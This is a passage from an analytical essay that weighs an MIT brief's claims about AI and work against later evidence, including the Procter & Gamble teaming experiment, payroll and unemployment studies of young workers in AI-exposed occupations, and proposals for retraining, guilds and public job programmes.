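The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly used small, artificial tasks. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports a much more realistic test, run at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. In it, 791 of the company's professionals spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July workshop). Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had produced them or how.

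Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 and pairs with AI 0.39. Technical staff working alone without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical.

This is good evidence of augmentation on the kind of creative task where Vaccaro and colleagues had found the most promise. It can't show synergy, because nobody asked the AI to produce proposals by itself. The missing comparison matters because many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in what they submitted.

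The results also cast some doubt on the idea that AI belongs in larger groups. Once a person had the AI, adding a human colleague raised average quality by only 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers estimate, very roughly, that 60 percent of the AI's benefit to people working alone came from it doing what a teammate would otherwise have done. A company that cares about average quality might conclude that it needs fewer people on each project.

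A company looking for a few outstanding ideas might keep people in pairs. About 15 percent of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 5.8 percent of those from individuals without it, although the advantage over individuals with AI fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). People also helped in choosing among ideas. Each participant or pair came up with five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with only about 37 percent for pairs with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the AI may have been too agreeable, where a human colleague would have argued. The AI users still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better to begin with.

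### Supervising the machine

By 2026 many companies had put AI into ordinary work. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, closely studied more than twenty companies as part of a three-year MIT project that drew on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies. They found that workers were moving from carrying out tasks to supervising them, the arrangement that Malone, Rus and Laubacher had wanted to leave behind. Some customer service representatives, for example, now watched over a customer's conversation with a bot instead of having the conversation themselves.

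Companies mostly used generative AI to speed up tedious tasks that kept people from more valuable work, to predict what experts in other departments would say about a project, and to help beginners do work that normally takes experience. The second use resembles what happened at Procter & Gamble, where one person with AI could cover the expertise of two.

Supervising can be a good job or a bad one. Armstrong and Shah compare nuclear plant operators, whose work is interesting and well paid, with people who mind automated machines in factories, who often earn less. Generative AI could create either kind of job, and they found that employers had a lot of freedom to decide which. Their evidence comes from interviews with companies that chose to take part, so it is more useful for showing how jobs are changing than for measuring whether supervised AI outperforms AI alone.

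The hotel reviews show why that question matters, because a supervisor who is worse at the task than the machine may make the results worse. The problem grows as the machine improves. By the arithmetic above, intervening helps only if c/b is greater than p/(1 − p). With an AI that is right 73 percent of the time, people must correct its mistakes at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoil its correct answers. The ratio must exceed 9 at 90 percent accuracy and 99 at 99 percent. Few people are likely to tell right answers from wrong ones that well, especially if they have stopped doing the work themselves and are losing the skill.

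That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. In medicine or bail decisions, a rare mistake can do extreme harm, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth keeping people involved to catch such mistakes, even if their involvement lowers average accuracy. This works only if the supervisors stay alert. MIT's executive summary of *Humans in the Loop* (2026) suggests that employers slip random errors into the work and reward people who notice them. Such a test would also give the employer an estimate of c.

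How soon this becomes a general problem depends on how many tasks AI does better than people. The experiments in the meta-analysis are from mid-2023 or earlier, and the Procter & Gamble workshops took place in mid-2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. AI has become much more capable since then, so the cases where AI alone does better than people alone (an effect of −0.54) have probably become more common, and those where people do better (0.46) rarer. But the change is uneven. Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (April 2026) reported that AI's work on specific workplace tasks was mostly just "minimally sufficient", which left plenty for a skilled person to improve.

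Malone told MIT Sloan that companies should redesign whole processes instead of just dividing the existing subtasks between people and AI. He did not conclude from his results that they should give up on combining the two. Vaccaro recommended that companies run randomized comparisons of people alone, AI alone and both together, because organizations tend to overestimate how well their current arrangements work.

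## The forecast for jobs and the advice that followed

The brief's third main claim was that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. Malone and colleagues thought mass unemployment unlikely, but they expected many jobs to change and some people who lost theirs to face a hard transition.

Malone, Rus and Laubacher state their claim about new jobs more strongly in their summary than in the policy chapter that defends it. In the summary, they write that AI creates "more new jobs than are lost". In the chapter, they only call it reasonable to assume that some jobs will go and that "new jobs will also be created", which would be true even if far more jobs were lost than created. Elsewhere in the chapter they expect the number of jobs to keep growing, so they probably did mean the stronger claim.

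Malone, Rus and Laubacher set no date for the changes they forecast, but they cited a McKinsey projection that 14 percent of the world's workers would have to change occupation, or greatly change how they worked, within a decade. The changes in their historical examples took generations, which implies a slow course. Autor and colleagues made the point explicitly in the Task Force's final report, writing that the effects of new technology were "unfolding gradually". They found that decades often passed between an invention and its effects on the workforce. Small manufacturers were slow to buy new kinds of robots, and large fleets of driverless vehicles had yet to appear. The technologies then changing work the most were the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing, which were already decades old. Autor and colleagues thought the slow pace would give governments time to prepare.

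### Farms, cash machines and British wages

In 1800, 90 percent of American workers worked in agriculture. Mechanical reapers and steam tractors helped bring the share down to 40 percent by 1900, and by 2000 it was under 2 percent. People moved into manufacturing and services, and services kept growing after factory employment peaked around 1970. Malone and colleagues used this history as their model for how AI would affect jobs.

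These figures are shares of the workforce, so they don't by themselves show that there was enough work for everyone. Autor and colleagues had better evidence, reporting that the fraction of adults in paid work rose for most of the past 125 years and that more than 60 percent of the jobs people did in 2018 had not yet been "invented" in 1940.

Simple algebra shows why farm work shrank. Suppose that one unit of a product takes *a* hours of work, that its price falls in proportion to *a*, and that each 1 percent fall in price raises sales by about ε percent. Sales are then proportional to a^(−ε), and total hours of work to a^(1−ε). Better machines therefore reduce employment in that industry if ε is below 1 and increase it if ε is above 1. Output per American farm worker grew nearly fifteen-fold in the second half of the 20th century, but people's demand for food is limited. With an ε of 0.5,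 for example, that growth would cut the hours by about three quarters. Banks kept about as many tellers after cash machines arrived, which is consistent with an ε close to 1.

Malone, Rus and Laubacher based their forecast for the economy as a whole on what Autor calls the insatiability of human demand. People who spend less on food buy something else, and somebody has to make it. Malone and his colleagues pointed out that a person in 1970 could hardly have imagined today's wind turbine technicians or information security analysts, which is one reason predictions of job losses sound more convincing than predictions of new jobs.

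The argument's weak point is its assumption that people will do the new work. Insatiable demand guarantees customers for new products, but it creates jobs only if people are better or cheaper than machines at enough of the new tasks. Farm machines could not teach, nurse or keep accounts, so displaced farm workers and their children could move into those jobs. AI might learn new tasks as quickly as displaced workers can. Autor and colleagues recognized this danger and wrote that automation could eventually reduce the number of jobs in which people are more productive.

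Economists usually reply that even if machines were better at everything, it would still make sense to use them where their advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. This holds as long as machines are scarce, but it doesn't establish how much the remaining work would pay. If an AI system can do an hour of a person's work for two dollars, few employers will offer that person much more than two dollars for it.

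Malone and his co-authors allowed for such a case with the words "unless there is a sharp break with the past", but they did not say what would count as a break. Human-level AI is the obvious candidate, since it could do both the old jobs and the new ones. Their confidence about jobs therefore depended on their belief that human-level AI was many decades away.

The speed of change also matters. Agriculture's share of American employment fell by about half a percentage point a year during the 19th century. At that rate, much of the adjustment can happen as older farmers retire and their children choose other work. If the same fall took 20 years, it would be 2.5 points a year, and many people would have to change occupation in mid-career. Even gradual change was hard on workers. Malone and colleagues acknowledged that working people in Britain waited several generations for real wages to grow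 during the Industrial Revolution, so many of those who were harmed did not live to benefit.

### What happened to jobs up to late 2026

There was no mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). The bank also estimated that construction linked to data centers employed 319,000 more people than its earlier trend would imply.

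Subtracting one number from the other wouldn't show that the brief was right, because they measure different kinds of things. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and many construction jobs end when the building is finished. Most importantly, a count of layoffs leaves out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI.

Most of the evidence of harm has appeared in hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, divided them into five groups, and compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

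| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | about +11% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | about −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |

The last two rows give the study's main result. Employment of young workers fell to 0.89 of its earlier level in exposed occupations and rose to 1.10 in less-exposed ones. The ratio of the two is 0.81, so employment of exposed young workers was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and base pay hardly changed.

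Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a relative fall of 16 percent in the November 2025 version of the paper. That estimate isn't directly comparable with the new one, because only the earlier one adjusted for events affecting whole firms. On the new measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent.

A relative gap can also exaggerate the loss of jobs. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 100 young people, and five people move from the exposed group to the other. Total employment is unchanged, but the exposed group now employs nearly 10 percent fewer young people than the other (95 against 105). Some movement like this seems likely. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that the new graduates most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they shifted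 to lower-paying sectors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less-exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they adjust for the education an occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

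They also have good reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Higher interest rates alone would not explain why the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

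In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found the same slowdown among people looking for work. Unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, particularly among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving or losing jobs at a faster rate.

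Unemployment can rise this way without a wave of layoffs. If a fraction *s* of employed people lose or leave their jobs each month and a fraction *f* of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at s/(s + f). With *s* at 1 percent and *f* at 25 percent, the rate is 3.8 percent. If *f* falls to 20 percent and *s* stays the same, the rate rises to 4.8 percent.

Economists at the Richmond Fed were more cautious about attributing the national slowdown to AI. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, also found that job-finding rates had fallen more among highly exposed workers. But in a companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculated that less-exposed workers accounted for roughly half of the decline since mid-2023, and they judged AI exposure an important but not dominant factor. Smith (2026),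 in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, for the Dallas Fed, likewise concluded that generative AI had reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it could do more efficiently than people.

The largest estimate comes from researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that these researchers found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The estimate depends heavily on assuming that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers mention interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

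### Why the studies disagree

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find that AI had harmed employment in this group, where one would most expect harm. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They focused on June through August 2026 because unemployment in this group runs nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work.

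They compared that summer with those of the previous four years, then checked whether recent graduates had done worse than older graduates and young people without degrees. This second comparison is a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the recent graduates' change to remove anything that affected both equally. They also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively searching, which added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate. They found no statistically significant increase in 2026 with any of these methods.

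Both this and the payroll results can be true. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed in the household survey. The payroll data then include one fewer young programmer, and the Census Bureau's earnings data include a graduate with lower pay.

The studies also cover different people. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons include all graduates, many of them in fields that AI hardly affects. If a fifth of these graduates worked in highly exposed fields and unemployment in those fields rose by three percentage points, the rate for the whole group would rise by only 0.6 points, which is hard to detect in a survey. Any unemployment that AI caused between 2023 and 2025 would also raise the baseline against which Fairlie and Wu compared 2026, making the increase look smaller.

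The payroll sample is large enough to follow young workers in particular occupations month by month, but it contains only firms that used ADP throughout the period, and these are larger than average. Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of the sample, and the researchers filled in what they could from each worker's other records.

Brookings' review *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems a little too cautious now that payroll records, unemployment data and graduates' earnings all point to trouble for young people entering occupations exposed to AI, though it is still uncertain how much of this AI has caused. There is much less disagreement about total employment. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found no widespread job losses in 2025, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who cite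 them, reached the same conclusion with data to June 2026.

These findings cannot confirm that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, because most of the jobs added since 2022 have no known connection to AI. For the workforce as a whole, the findings fit the Task Force's expectation of gradual change. But young people in exposed occupations have seen the change come within four years, which leaves much less time to prepare than Autor and colleagues had hoped.

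### Advice to schools and employers

Malone and colleagues modeled their education advice on the High School Movement of the early 20th century. As farm work disappeared, American states built high schools and began to require attendance until age 16, and by mid-century the country had the best-educated population in the world. The researchers wanted a similar expansion of two-year and four-year colleges. They argued that every high school should have a qualified computer science teacher and that pupils should learn "computational thinking", which means breaking a problem into parts that a person or a computer could work through. They also wanted community colleges to offer short courses and apprenticeships matched to local employers.

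The payroll findings make part of this advice look doubtful. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from textbooks. It has grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe codified knowledge as "the core of formal education". More years in college may therefore protect people less than more years in high school once did. Apprenticeships look more promising, because they let people gain experience they might otherwise have gained in a first job. The advice to teach social skills, which Malone and his co-authors expected to become more valuable, also looks more promising.

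Malone, Rus and Laubacher also suggested letting students gain experience on online crowdsourcing platforms. Many of these platforms average people's contributions or select the best, so a beginner's poor work does little harm. But work that is easy to divide up and send out online is often easy to give to an AI system too.

Malone, Rus and Laubacher advised businesses to use AI to help people achieve better results instead of just replacing them, and to retrain employees whose jobs were changing or disappearing. The employment figures are encouraging because they are better in occupations where people use AI as an assistant. But they compare occupations, so they don't show that a company could keep more staff by using AI differently.

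Retraining by employers also leaves out people without jobs. The brief cites a survey of nearly 4,000 American workers, which found that almost 60 percent had taken part in formal training from their employer in the previous year. Such training can help an accountant whose tasks are changing, but not a graduate whom no firm has hired, and the recent damage seems to have fallen mostly on such graduates.

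### Guilds, Bit Source and a "Digital WPA"

For people without a steady employer, Malone and colleagues recommended guilds, the worker organizations that Malone and Laubacher had written about in 2003. A guild could provide insurance, training, pensions and a professional identity. It could also insure its members' incomes. Members would pay in a percentage of their earnings in good times and receive a guaranteed minimum in bad times. Because the guild would lose money on members without work, it would have a reason to train them and find them jobs. Freelancers Union in New York already offered insurance plans, and a startup called Trupo sold freelancers insurance against uneven income.

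This arrangement can cover ordinary bad luck, but it works badly when a shock hits a whole occupation. If a fraction *q* of members are out of work and each receives a fraction *m* of normal income, working members must contribute qm/(1 − q) of their income, before running costs. With 5 percent out of work and a guarantee of half of normal income, each working member would contribute 2.6 percent. If AI put 30 percent out of work, the contribution would rise to 21 percent, and members who still had work would be tempted to leave.

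A guild for one occupation is the most vulnerable to this, though Malone and his co-authors thought it a natural way to start. They also suggested guilds based on a shared school, employer or region, which would spread the risk better if their members did different kinds of work. They recognized that guilds would mainly suit people with skills in demand. For poorly paid online pieceworkers, such as content moderators, they favored labor unions and the same labor standards that protect ordinary employees.

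Community organizations were meant to reach displaced workers whom national programs might miss. The brief's example was Bit Source, a small company in eastern Kentucky that trained former miners as programmers. Rusty Justice and Lynn Parrish, who both came from the coal industry, started it in 2014. In 2015, ten trainees earned $15 an hour during a 22-week course. The company then paid them competitive local salaries and hoped to eventually match their mining pay.

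The miners learned to code quickly, but the company took longer to win customers' trust. This is useful evidence that people can move between very different occupations, though ten trainees are too few to show how many miners could do it. The choice of occupation also looks worse now, because software development is among the work most exposed to AI. Anyone who designs a retraining program has to guess which jobs will still exist when the trainees finish, and Malone and colleagues had stressed how hard it was to predict what computers would be able to do.

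Malone, Rus and Laubacher addressed their most expensive recommendations to government. They said it should spend more on colleges and retraining, and revise employment law for work that fits neither ordinary employment nor independent contracting. It could also create jobs directly. The Works Progress Administration (WPA) gave work to unemployed Americans during the Depression, and in May 2020 Malone proposed a "Digital WPA" for people who had lost their jobs in the pandemic. They would earn money and, if they lacked technical skills, could learn some. The brief extends the idea to workers displaced by AI.

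Direct job creation has an advantage over retraining because it can help people who have never had a job. It is less clear now whether the jobs should be digital, because AI does so much digital work. Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, has made a similar proposal for different jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for work in caregiving, education and public services, and would put full employment ahead of cash payments to people without jobs. Malone, Rus and Laubacher took no side on such payments. They wrote that a universal basic income had supporters in Silicon Valley, and critics who thought it too expensive and feared it would deprive people of the meaning they find in work.
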